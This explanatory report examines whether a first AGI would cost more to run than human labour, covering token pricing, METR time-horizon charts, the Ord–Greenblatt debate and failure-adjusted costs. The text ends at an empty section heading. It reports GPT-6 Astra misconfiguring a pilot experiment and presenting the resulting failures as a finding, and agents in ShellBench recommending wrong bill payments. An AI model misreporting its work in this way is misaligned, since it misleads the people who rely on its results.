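# Would the First AGI Be Too Expensive to Run, and How Fast Would the Cost Fall?

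## What it costs to run an AI model, and when that is too much

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Boaz Barak's 2022 essay *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* sorts the term's many other senses into four, ranging from a machine with a perfect SAT score to one that is conscious or superintelligent. One of the middle options is close to this report's definition: a system that can do the work of an above-average employee in many industries, excluding jobs that require physical presence.

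No system clearly meets that standard yet. OpenAI's president announced an "AGI era" when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). But GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, in a comparison that OpenAI's rival Anthropic published in November on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best model in that comparison scored 41.3%.

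The first AGI might have little effect on the wider economy for a time if running it cost more than paying people to do the same work. Some people expect it to be cheap enough to run in huge numbers of copies immediately, since the chips used to train it could then run the copies. Others, including the philosopher Toby Ord, expect it to cost more than human labour at first, because it may need a lot of computing for each task.

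### From tokens to chip time

The AI models discussed here are language models, which read and write text in tokens. A token averages about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, by the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it. The model first reads the prompt, the text that the user sends, and can process all of its tokens in parallel. It then writes the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before computing the next. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 consecutive passes through the model, which is why output costs more than input, as Rijo explains in *Explaining inference cost* (2026).

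Each pass uses chips for a short time that depends mostly on the model's size. In the standard design, the number of arithmetic operations per token roughly equals the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Boaz Barak used this rule to estimate the cost of tokens in dollars. An Nvidia A100, a leading AI chip when he wrote, could do about 300 trillion operations a second at its peak and rented for about $1 an hour. In theory, a model with one trillion parameters should therefore produce about a million tokens for a dollar. Measured speeds and prices at the time suggested at most 10,000, a hundred times fewer.

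He then estimated how many tokens an hour of human work takes. A person speaks roughly 200 tokens a minute, or about 10,000 an hour, so matching speech alone would have cost about $1 an hour with a trillion-parameter model. But workers think more than they say, and a model may need 10 to 100 attempts at a problem before one is good enough. Allowing for both, he estimated 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour of human work. That came to between $10 and $100 an hour for every trillion parameters, so a model with 10 trillion parameters would have cost $100 to $1,000 an hour. The hardware prices, from 2022, are now badly out of date. The method still works, but its least reliable input is still the number of tokens that an hour of skilled work requires.

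Chips also cost money while they wait for requests. Rijo notes that running a chip at a third of its capacity makes every answer about three times as expensive as it needs to be. He also cites Google's figures for its Gemini app. The median text prompt used 0.10 watt-hours of electricity in the active AI chips alone, and 0.24 when Google included idle machines, supporting processors and cooling. Estimates based on a chip's peak speed, like the one above before its correction, leave out idle time and this extra electricity.

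### Training once, running every time

Before a model can answer anything, its developer has to train it by adjusting its parameters over a very large body of text and practice tasks. The developer pays for training once per model and can spread that cost over everyone who uses it. If training costs F and users run N tasks, each task costs F/N + c, where c is the cost of running it. A training run of $5 billion adds $5 to each task if users run a billion tasks, and 5 cents if they run a hundred billion. The running cost per task does not fall in this way, because later tasks occupy chips for as long as the first one did.

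The question about a first AGI is therefore about inference. By the time the system exists, someone has already paid to train it, and the remaining cost is that of each further hour of work. Boaz Barak similarly thought that a system that cost more than $100 billion to train might never be built, while one that cost $1,000 an hour to use might well be built but would be unlikely to replace human workers at scale.

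Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, ahead of a sale of shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. That last category includes some inference, since Anthropic's engineers run Claude for their own work. Serving customers brought in far more than it cost, and research on future models was the main reason for the company's operating loss over the six months, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts at $693 million.

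### How tokens add up to the cost of a task

Developers charge by the token, and charge more for output than for input. The table lists standard rates in dollars per million tokens, taken from the developers' own pages in October and November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are their developers' top general models, and the other two are cheaper alternatives. The last column gives the discounted rate for text that the model has already processed and the developer has stored (in a "cache").

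| Model | Source | Input | Output | Re-read input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's *Flagship models* | $8 | $40 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |

At $40 per million output tokens, the 100,000 to a million tokens that Barak allowed for an hour of human work would cost $4 to $40. But his token count was a guess, and the systems that do the hardest work today can use far more.

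Reasoning models are one cause, because they write out a chain of intermediate steps before answering, which the user usually does not see but pays for at the output rate. Rijo gives the example of Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs about 0.9 cents. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same question costs about 11 cents, twelve times as much, and the visible answer may be no longer. Buyers can partly control this. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for the model of that name, lists five levels of reasoning effort from "low" to "max". Using more computing on each task, through longer reasoning or more attempts, is called inference scaling.

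An agent is a model that works through a task in many turns, opening files, running programs and using the results to decide what to do next. At each turn it re-reads the whole conversation so far, which adds another kind of cost. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts this re-reading at 96% to 99% of what coding agents spend on tokens.

A made-up example shows where that figure holds and where it probably does not. Suppose an agent takes 100 turns, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, 500 written by the model and 1,500 from file contents and test results. The conversation ends at 200,000 tokens, but by then the model has re-read 9.9 million tokens of earlier text. At the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, the re-reading costs about $4, the writing costs $2, and putting the new material into storage costs another $2 (OpenAI charges $10 per million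 tokens for that). Re-reading makes up over 97% of the tokens but only half of the $8 bill. Without the discount for stored text, the bill would exceed $80. Because the model re-reads all the earlier turns on each new one, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the re-reading, unless the agent trims the conversation as it goes.

Anthropic's estimate also suggests that re-reading accounts for a smaller share of spending than Woolf thought. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of re-reading by 75% and left the input and output rates unchanged. Woolf inferred that using the model had become 70% to 75% cheaper. Anthropic put the saving at about 25% on typical workloads, according to Tom's Hardware, which would make re-reading at most a third of the typical bill. Typical workloads include a lot of work other than coding, so both figures can be roughly right for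 different users.

The length of a job is still the main thing to watch. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can work on a problem for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, each a separate copy of a model generating its own tokens. Such a job can end in a very large bill even if the price per token is low. Conversely, a model with a high price per token can be cheaper per task if it needs fewer tokens and retries, which is what OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to do.

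The useful measure for comparing an AI with people is therefore its hourly cost, which is the cost of having the AI do a task divided by the hours a skilled human would need for it. If an AI does a 40-hour job for $400, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in 20 minutes.

### Price and cost

The rates in the table are what customers pay, not what the developer pays for chips, electricity and buildings. Outsiders rarely see the developer's costs. A company can set prices below its running costs to win customers, or above them to recover what it spent on training. Rijo recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because subscribers used it so much.

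Prices can also change when the model stays the same. Google lists one of its Flash models at $0.75 per million input tokens until the end of 2026 and $1.50 from January 1, when the output price also doubles. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% about five weeks after announcing the model. Woolf thinks it reasonable to assume that OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices this year in reaction to each other. Franzen reports that OpenAI credits better inference and caching for the low prices of the next generation. Both explanations could be true. Price also depends on speed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges half the standard rate to buyers who can wait and three times the standard rate for the fastest service, rising to six times in March 2027.

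Anthropic's prospectus shows how much price and cost can diverge. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, the company took in $1.16 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 and spent $1.02 billion, or 88 cents of every dollar, on serving customers. In the same period a year later, it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion, or about 15 cents of every dollar. Customers were then paying, on average, nearly seven times what it cost to serve them, not counting the fees Anthropic pays to resellers. List prices alone would not have revealed most of this change. Some of it may reflect scarcity more than efficiency, since Anthropic says customers wanted more computing than it had.

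The gap between price and running cost could matter a good deal for a first AGI. If it sold for $3,000 per hour of human work at Anthropic's recent margin, it would cost the developer about $440 to run. Customers would compare the $3,000 with the cost of hiring people, while the developer would consider the $440 when deciding whether to use the system for its own research.

### Four thresholds for "too expensive"

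Whether an AI system is "too expensive" depends on who is paying and for what. It can cost more than a human does for the same work, more than the work is worth to any buyer, or more than its developer can fund. It can also need more chips than are available. People arguing about the first AGI often switch between these meanings.

The most familiar comparison sets the AI's hourly cost against what an employer pays for an hour of skilled human work, including overheads. The AI's cost has to include failed attempts. Suppose each attempt costs a, checking it costs v, and the system succeeds with probability p. If the checks catch every failure, a completed task costs (a + v)/p on average. For example, if an attempt costs $40, a check costs $20 and the success rate is 60%, a completed task costs $100 on average. Libnanews (2026) reports Anthropic's advice to compare the cost per completed task,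 and adds that nobody publishes a standard price for the human time spent on checking. For difficult work, that time could be the larger part of the cost.

Some work is worth far more than a person charges for it. A company whose payment system has failed may lose more in an hour than its engineers earn in a year, and it would pay an AI thirty times their wage to find the fault quickly. OpenAI's premium rates for speed suggest that it expects to find buyers of roughly this kind. A system is too expensive in this second sense only if there is no task for which the result, or getting it sooner, is worth the cost. That limit is much higher than a wage, though only a small amount of work may be worth that much.

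Developers can also fund uses that no customer would pay for. They may run a model at a loss to gain market share, or use it for their own research. They have large sums to spend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand but has committed roughly $800 billion to future computing. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, but stresses that these figures come from press reports, not an official filing. Investors evidently tolerate losses on that scale, at least while they expect growth.

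Even a buyer with enough money cannot run a model if there are not enough chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing capacity, and that the short-term capacity it sometimes has to buy typically costs more per unit. Boaz Barak argued in 2022 that, contrary to a common assumption, AI software cannot be copied for free, because models already needed dozens of chips just to hold their parameters and larger ones would need more. A shortage of chips also raises the price. If a system is cheap to run but the available chips can run only a few thousand copies, buyers will bid for them, and the price can rise above the human wage even though the running cost is below it.

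A system can fail the comparison with human labour and pass the other three tests. Suppose an AGI costs its developer $3,000 to do what a human researcher does in an hour for $100. The developer wants the equivalent of 1,000 extra researchers for a year, at 2,000 hours each. People would cost $200 million and the AGI would cost $6 billion, thirty times as much. Yet $6 billion is about half of what Anthropic was spending per year on training, research and internal use in early 2026, so a developer of that size could fund it. The work would take about a third of the company's computing at that time, so the chips exist, although the company would have to cut back other projects. The remaining test is whether the work is worth the price to the buyer, which here is the developer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan, and that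 the company will lose to its rivals without it. A firm that believes this might well pay, especially if it could not find 1,000 more researchers of the same quality at any salary.

Nobody would use this system to replace accountants, but it could still speed up the firm's research years before it was competitive in the ordinary labour market.

### How long the expensive period lasts

The expensive period is the time from the first AGI's appearance until its cost falls to a stated threshold, C\*. Its length depends on C\*, the launch cost (C0) and the yearly cost factor (r). The launch cost is the cost of doing the work with the first system able to do it, at the time that system appears. The yearly cost factor is the number the cost is divided by each year, so r = 10 means a 90% fall.

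After t years the cost is C0/r^t. Setting this equal to C\* and solving for t gives

t = ln(C0/C\*) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the launch cost is $3,000 per hour of human work and the threshold is $100. The cost has to fall by a factor of 30, and ln(30) is about 3.40. If cost falls fivefold each year, ln(5) is about 1.61 and t is 2.1 years, or about 25 months. If it falls thirteenfold, ln(13) is about 2.56 and t is 1.3 years, or about 16 months. Neither rate is extreme beside the measured ones, which run from 9 to 900 a year in one set of estimates that Rijo relays.

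The falling cost in this formula is the fixed-ability cost, which is the lowest cost, at a given date, of reaching a set level of performance with any available model. The first AGI itself need not become cheaper. Its developer may withdraw it, and the expensive period still ends if a smaller successor does the same work at a thirtieth of the cost. Where possible, r should be calculated from costs. An r calculated from prices also includes changes in profit margins, and Anthropic's accounts show that this effect can be a factor of six in one year.

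Any of the four thresholds can be used to set C\*. A wage can be used directly, as can the value of an hour's work to the buyer who needs it most. A developer's budget has to be divided by the number of hours wanted. For example, $6 billion for 20 million hours, the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, gives a C\* of $300, which the system above would reach in 17 months at r = 5. Chip supply works the same way, with computing in place of dollars, except that the threshold changes as manufacturers deliver more chips. Wages and budgets also change, but the formula treats them as fixed. It also assumes a constant r, which is the assumption most likely to fail over a long period.

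If C0 is already at or below C\*, there is no expensive period, as those who expect a cheap first AGI predict. If C0 is higher, the wait grows only with its logarithm, so even a very high launch cost adds less delay than it might seem. Multiplying C0 by ten, from $3,000 to $30,000 an hour, adds about 17 months to the wait at r = 5 and about 11 months at r = 13. Halving the speed of progress can lengthen the wait by more than that. If the launch cost is $3,000 an hour and only halves each year, it takes almost five years to reach $100.

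## What today's AI agents cost per hour of human work

The hourly cost depends on how much is spent running the agent and how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. The spending is easy to add up from token counts and list prices, but the human time is much harder to get because someone has to find those people, give them the tasks and time them.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has done this for a large collection of tasks, mostly in software. It uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled human two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

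However, the amount METR spends on testing a model is a poor guide to the model's hourly cost. METR intends its headline time horizons to show the best a model can do, so it lets the model keep working until more tokens stop improving the results, and often well beyond. As a result, METR can spend many times what was needed to get the same performance.

### Ord's reading of METR's chart

In December 2025 Toby Ord found a way around this problem. He used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the time horizon that several models reached at each level of spending per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. METR's line for human engineers is nearly straight, since eight hours of an engineer's time cost about eight times as much as one. The models' curves rise steeply at first, then flatten out.

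Ord added lines of constant hourly cost. If C is the spending per task and T is the time horizon in hours, the hourly cost is h = C/T. Taking logarithms gives

log T = log C − log h

so each hourly cost appears on the chart as a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper ones lie further to the left. For each model, Ord found the line that just touches its curve. The point of contact, which he calls the sweet spot, is the lowest hourly cost the model ever achieves. There, 1% more spending buys a 1% longer task. Beyond it, each extra dollar buys less.

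Ord also marked the point where more spending buys almost nothing. He put it where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so that 10% more spending buys only a 1% longer task. He concedes that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but the point roughly matches where the curves visibly flatten and is close to what METR's headline horizons measure.

The table gives his readings and adds two calculated columns. The first shows the cost of one attempt, where he states the task length, and the second shows the hourly cost as a share of the engineer's.

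| Model and point on its curve | Hourly cost | One attempt | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, cheapest point | $0.40 | | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, cheapest point | $0.40 | | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, start of final plateau | $13 | | 11% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | $10 | 11% |
| o3, cheapest point | $40 | | 33% |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 | 100% |
| o3, full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | 292% |
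| Human engineer, at best | $120 | | 100% |

The two rows for GPT-5 show how quickly the cost can rise near the limit of a model's ability. The longer task takes a human 2.7 times as long as the shorter one, but GPT-5's cost per attempt is about 25 times as high. An engineer would charge $90 for the 45-minute task and $240 for the two-hour task. GPT-5 was much cheaper than the engineer on the shorter task and no cheaper on the longer one, and it failed half the time on both.

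On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and where their curves flatten. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising and that growing spending on inference explained part of METR's trend. If he is right, the headline trend predicts when an agent can first do a month-long job, but nobody would want to pay for it until later.

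The main weakness Ord acknowledges in this analysis is that, judging by METR's page, the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were still estimates that METR had based on the cost of an older model, o1. He would not be surprised if they were several times too high. Dividing o3's $350 by three would give about $117, just below the engineer's hourly cost, and the three highest AI figures in the table are all for OpenAI models. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between these models and the rest, which supports his suspicion. Ord also had only a handful of models, and he compared hourly cost with time horizon, not release date, so he did not directly measure a trend over time.

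### Longer tasks, or more computing for the same task?

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt disputes Ord's conclusion. He accepts that agents now use far more computing per task, but points out that longer tasks also cost more when humans do them. He therefore uses "inference scaling" only for increases in spending relative to the cost of a human doing the same task.

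Suppose an agent does a one-hour job for $12 when an engineer would charge $120, and its successor does an eight-hour job for $96 when the engineer would charge $960. The cost per job has risen eightfold, but the agent still costs a tenth as much as the engineer, and the next model could take on even longer jobs at the same ratio. If the successor had instead cost $960 for the eight-hour job, it would be no cheaper than the engineer, and another improvement of that kind would make it more expensive.

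Greenblatt expects a typical model's horizon to grow in proportion to spending at first, as a human's does, and then to level off. More capable models keep up the proportional growth for longer tasks, and he thinks this was most of the progress in 2025. One likely exception is AI systems' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which he thinks depended partly on using much more computing relative to human cost. Where answers are easy to check, he can imagine that eight times the computing would double the horizon, so each doubling would quadruple the agent's cost relative to the human's. These are his judgements, and he says he drew his curves from made-up data.

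Greenblatt and Ord disagree less than it might seem. Ord's hourly cost divides spending by human time, so it measures the same thing as Greenblatt's share of human cost, as the last column of the table shows. Ord also wrote that a tripling of task costs each year would do no harm if horizons tripled too. They disagree about whether the share has been rising from one generation of models to the next.

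Ord's chart gives some support to each of them. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude Sonnet 3.5 and could handle longer tasks, yet its lowest hourly cost was the same, as Greenblatt would predict. But on METR's later chart, o1 does better at small token budgets than the newer o3 and GPT-5. That fits the view that developers were training models to make use of long reasoning, which Ord also discusses in a separate argument about reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The points where the curves flatten are weaker evidence because, by construction, they lie where extra spending buys little, so almost any model looks expensive there.

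A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. If the cost of a task at the horizon also grows eightfold, the cost per hour of human work stays the same. It doubles if the task cost grows sixteenfold and halves if the task cost grows fourfold.

The answer depends on where along each model's spending curve the tester stops. A better test would fix the budget at, say, 10% of human cost and record the longest task that each new model can do half the time on that budget. If that length grows as fast as METR's headline horizon, Greenblatt is right. If it grows much more slowly, the headline horizons increasingly depend on spending close to a human wage, and Ord is right. This test would require a spending curve for each successive model, at its actual prices.

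### Cost figures from 2026

None of the following figures is a substitute for that test, but some of them bear on it.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports what each one costs to run on the tasks in its index. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task, according to the company's figures cited in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). The model generated 275 million tokens across the index, almost four times the median. In September, the average cost per task was $7.63 for Fable 5.1 and $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra, which scored the same, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*.

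The increase from $7.63 to $26.54 does not prove that Ord was right, because Artificial Analysis often changes the tasks in its index, including twice within about a week in September, and the two figures may not cover the same work. The 45 minutes are also the model's working time, not the time a person would need. At $120 an hour, $26.54 buys about 13 minutes of an engineer's time, so an attempt by Fable 5.2 is cheaper than a person if the average task would take that person longer than 13 minutes. In the September figures, two models of similar ability differ more than twofold in cost, so any trend drawn through a few models depends heavily on which ones are included.

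*The Price of Progress* (2025) covers a longer period and finds that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even while the price of a given level of performance fell. Where the cost rose, this is evidence against Greenblatt's view, because the questions in a fixed benchmark do not get longer, so the cost also rose relative to a human's. The result supports him where the cost stayed flat and scores improved. These benchmarks consist largely of short questions, however, so they are weak evidence about jobs that take days.

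For very long jobs, the most useful figure comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI in which models rebuild 25 real programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that a single run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days, and that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months. The run cost about $22 per hour of human work if that task would take an engineer three weeks (120 hours), or about $5 per hour if it would take three months. Even if only one run in four succeeded, the three-week figure would be about $87 per hour of completed work, before any checking.

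That is less than the $120 an hour that GPT-5 cost on two-hour tasks, even though this job was at least sixty times as long. This suggests that hourly costs have not risen steadily with task length, which favours Greenblatt's view. But it is only one run, and the benchmark probably suits agents well because success has a clear test, which is whether the rebuilt program behaves like the original. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model at the time, solved 56% of the benchmark's tasks.

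OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers are heavy users of agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Dividing $2,400 by those hours gives roughly $53 for each hour that an agent runs. Cost per agent-hour is useful for estimating how many agents the world's chips could support, but it differs from cost per hour of human work because an agent may do a lot or very little of a human's work in an hour.

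OpenAI's staff survey allows a rough conversion. The median respondent would trade 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so the agents add two thirds of a researcher's work per person, or a little over five hours a day. At $2,400 a day, that is about $450 per hour of human work. The figure could easily be several times too high or too low, because it relies on opinions about a hypothetical trade and assumes that research divides neatly among people. It also uses list prices. If OpenAI's costs were as small a share of its prices as Anthropic's were in early 2026, the computing would cost OpenAI less than $70 per hour of human work.

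An AI developer may pay well above a human wage for research, so OpenAI's figures may reflect the work's value to the company as much as how cheaply agents can do it.

The human hours in these calculations are uncertain too. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks overstate what agents can do, because a program must be able to mark benchmark tasks right or wrong, and real work is messier. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google, which show agents handling much shorter tasks than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's estimates for October put success at 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If agents fail more often on real work, an hour of it costs more than the benchmarks suggest. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*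 that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Paying for failed attempts

Ord's figures are costs per attempt, and half of the attempts fail. With the earlier correction for failure, the cost per completed task is (a + v)/p, where a is the cost of an attempt, v the cost of checking it and p the success rate. If an attempt costs $60, a check costs $20 and the success rate is 50%, each completed task costs $160.

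This correction can matter more than the price of tokens. For example, GPT-5 costs $10 an attempt on 45-minute tasks. If an engineer paid $120 an hour needs a quarter of the task's length to check each result, checking adds $22.50 an attempt, and a completed task costs $65, or about $87 per hour of human work. The agent is still cheaper than the engineer, but by a much smaller margin than at Ord's $13. If GPT-5 were free, the hourly cost would still be $60, all of it for the engineer's checking, which only more reliable agents or easier checks can reduce.

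People also fail at tasks. Greenblatt defines a task's length as the time in which a randomly chosen person from the reference group has a 50% chance of completing it. An employer hiring from such a group would also pay for failed attempts, so the wage should be corrected for failures in the same way as the agents' cost.

The formula assumes that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, which is often untrue. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase benchmark gives agents office work from long projects with thousands of scattered emails, messages and files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, cost over $31 a task and met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. Arize, which sells AI evaluation tools, divides that cost by the success rate to get about $1,000 for each fully correct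 result. But 3% of 91 is about three tasks. If the model always succeeds at those three and always fails at the others, the three cost $31 each and more attempts won't complete the rest.

Poor checking can also make an agent look less expensive while raising its true cost. Suppose that the check on the earlier agent, with a $60 attempt, a $20 check and a 50% success rate, catches only 80% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, 50 are correct and 10 are wrong but pass the check. The buyer has paid $8,000 for 60 accepted results, or $133 each, compared with $160 if the check caught every failure. But if each wrong result later does $1,000 of damage, the true cost per accepted result is $300.

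Better models may produce work that is harder to review. The Decoder reports that weaker models fail visibly on AA-Briefcase, by missing files or producing unusable work, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that only emerge from combining several sources. To catch these mistakes, a reviewer has to read those sources too, and may end up redoing much of the job.

An agent with access to email or bank accounts can also do harm before anyone checks its work, even when it completes the task. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of personal errands in a simulated set of emails, calendars and receipts. About 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. The buyer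 risks such harm on every attempt, so its expected cost belongs in the formula with a and v, and could easily be the largest term for an agent that can move money.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Benchmarks have to simplify work in order to grade it. Epoch AI has tried to avoid this by giving models its own staff's tasks and holding them to the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capability, all fell short of that standard.

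*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in an earlier round in October, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch scored each result against a list of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. It adds that Epoch would have rejected every result, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

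The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. This is the expensive kind of error described above, because the write-up would look sound to anyone who did not check the set-up.

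The test makes agents look less useful than they are because it leaves out work they can already do. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are dropped once models can do them, models will keep failing at the tasks that remain.

Hong and colleagues' summary gives scores but no costs. If an agent never produces an acceptable result, it has no finite cost per success, however cheap the tokens are. A failed result can still save money if an employee can repair it. Suppose an eight-hour task costs $960 for an engineer to do alone, and an agent produces a flawed draft for $60. If the engineer can find and fix the problems in three hours, the total is $420. If the repairs take eight hours, the total is $1,020, which is $60 more than without the agent. A buyer cannot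 tell from a score of 65% which of these to expect. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, in which case a draft that is 65% right could leave much more than 35% of the work to do.

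## Whether a first AGI would cost more to run than today's agents

Today's agents cost from a small fraction of an engineer's wage to several times that wage, depending on how close a task is to the limit of their ability. An AGI would also have to do the work they still can't do. Its running cost would depend largely on how much of that gap developers close through better training, which is a one-time cost, rather than through more computing on every task.

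Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the first AGI could be expensive to run. Developers had previously improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Ord wrote that if that trend had continued, the first human-level systems might have cost much less than human labour. Their owner could have made a large profit from their work and spent it on running more copies.

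By early 2025, however, anonymous employees of leading companies were telling reporters that models much larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had brought only modest gains. Good training text may have been running out. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, gave better answers when it used more computing on each question. Ord argued that if progress continued this way, each tenfold increase in inference computing could raise the cost of running a system up to tenfold. The first human-level AI might then cost more than hiring a person for a while, which would give researchers and governments time to examine it before it changed the economy.

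Current prices give an idea of how many tenfold rises that would take. At the pace of ordinary speech, about 10,000 tokens an hour, a model priced at $40 per million output tokens costs 40 cents an hour. If it could do the engineer's job without any further thought, it would cost one three-hundredth of the engineer's $120. To cost as much as the engineer, it would have to write 300 times as many tokens, which is about two and a half tenfold rises. Developers have already made larger jumps. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

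The average cost of a job would rise less than this if only part of the work needed long reasoning. If 1% of an engineer's tasks needed 1,000 times the usual computing and the rest needed no extra, the average cost would be about 11 times as high. If 10% of the tasks needed it, the average would be about 100 times as high.

### How much training an extra dollar of inference replaces

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of computing:

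effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as five times as much pre-training (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The exponent of 0.7 comes from earlier studies, including one on board games, which suggested a value between 0.5 and 1.

A model pre-trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference should perform like one pre-trained with 10^26.8 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The extra inference is four orders of magnitude, and each is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, for a total of 2.8. The developer avoids a training run about 600 times as large, but every answer costs 10,000 times as much.

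More pre-training also raises the running cost, though by much less. In the standard recipe, a developer with ten times the computing power makes the model about 3.2 times larger and trains it on about 3.2 times as much text. Only the larger size makes each token more expensive to produce. The table combines this with Ord's rule to show how much the running cost would rise if an AGI needed the equivalent of 10 or 100 times the pre-training of today's best models. Those multiples are only examples, since nobody knows how much an AGI would need.

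| How developers close the gap | Rise in running cost, tenfold gap | Rise in running cost, hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Better training of a model of the same size | none | none |
| Larger model with more text | 3 times | 10 times |
| Half larger model, half inference | 9 times | 85 times |
| Inference alone | 27 times | 720 times |

In October, Ord restated his argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit. Because he wrote both papers, the second is not independent support for the first, but it is more cautious. It says that ten times the inference "can" be worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training, and that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. The most expensive case in the table, at 720 times, is close to that limit. Ord also points out that the extra computing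 may slow the system down instead of reducing how many copies can run, so an AI that depends on very long reasoning could take longer over a job than a person.

The rule also works better for some kinds of work than others. Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks where answers are objectively verifiable, as in some mathematics and programming, and where people also need a long time to think. An AGI would have to do nearly all intellectual work, much of which is hard to check. One reader of a related post by Ryan Kidd quoted coding research that found results often stopped improving after about ten attempts and then got worse when the checker was slightly imperfect.

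The first AGI is less likely to be extremely expensive to run if today's models can't do some parts of the work no matter how much they reason. Spending more to run those models would not produce an AGI, so the first one would have to wait for better training.

### Kidd's argument from the price of o3

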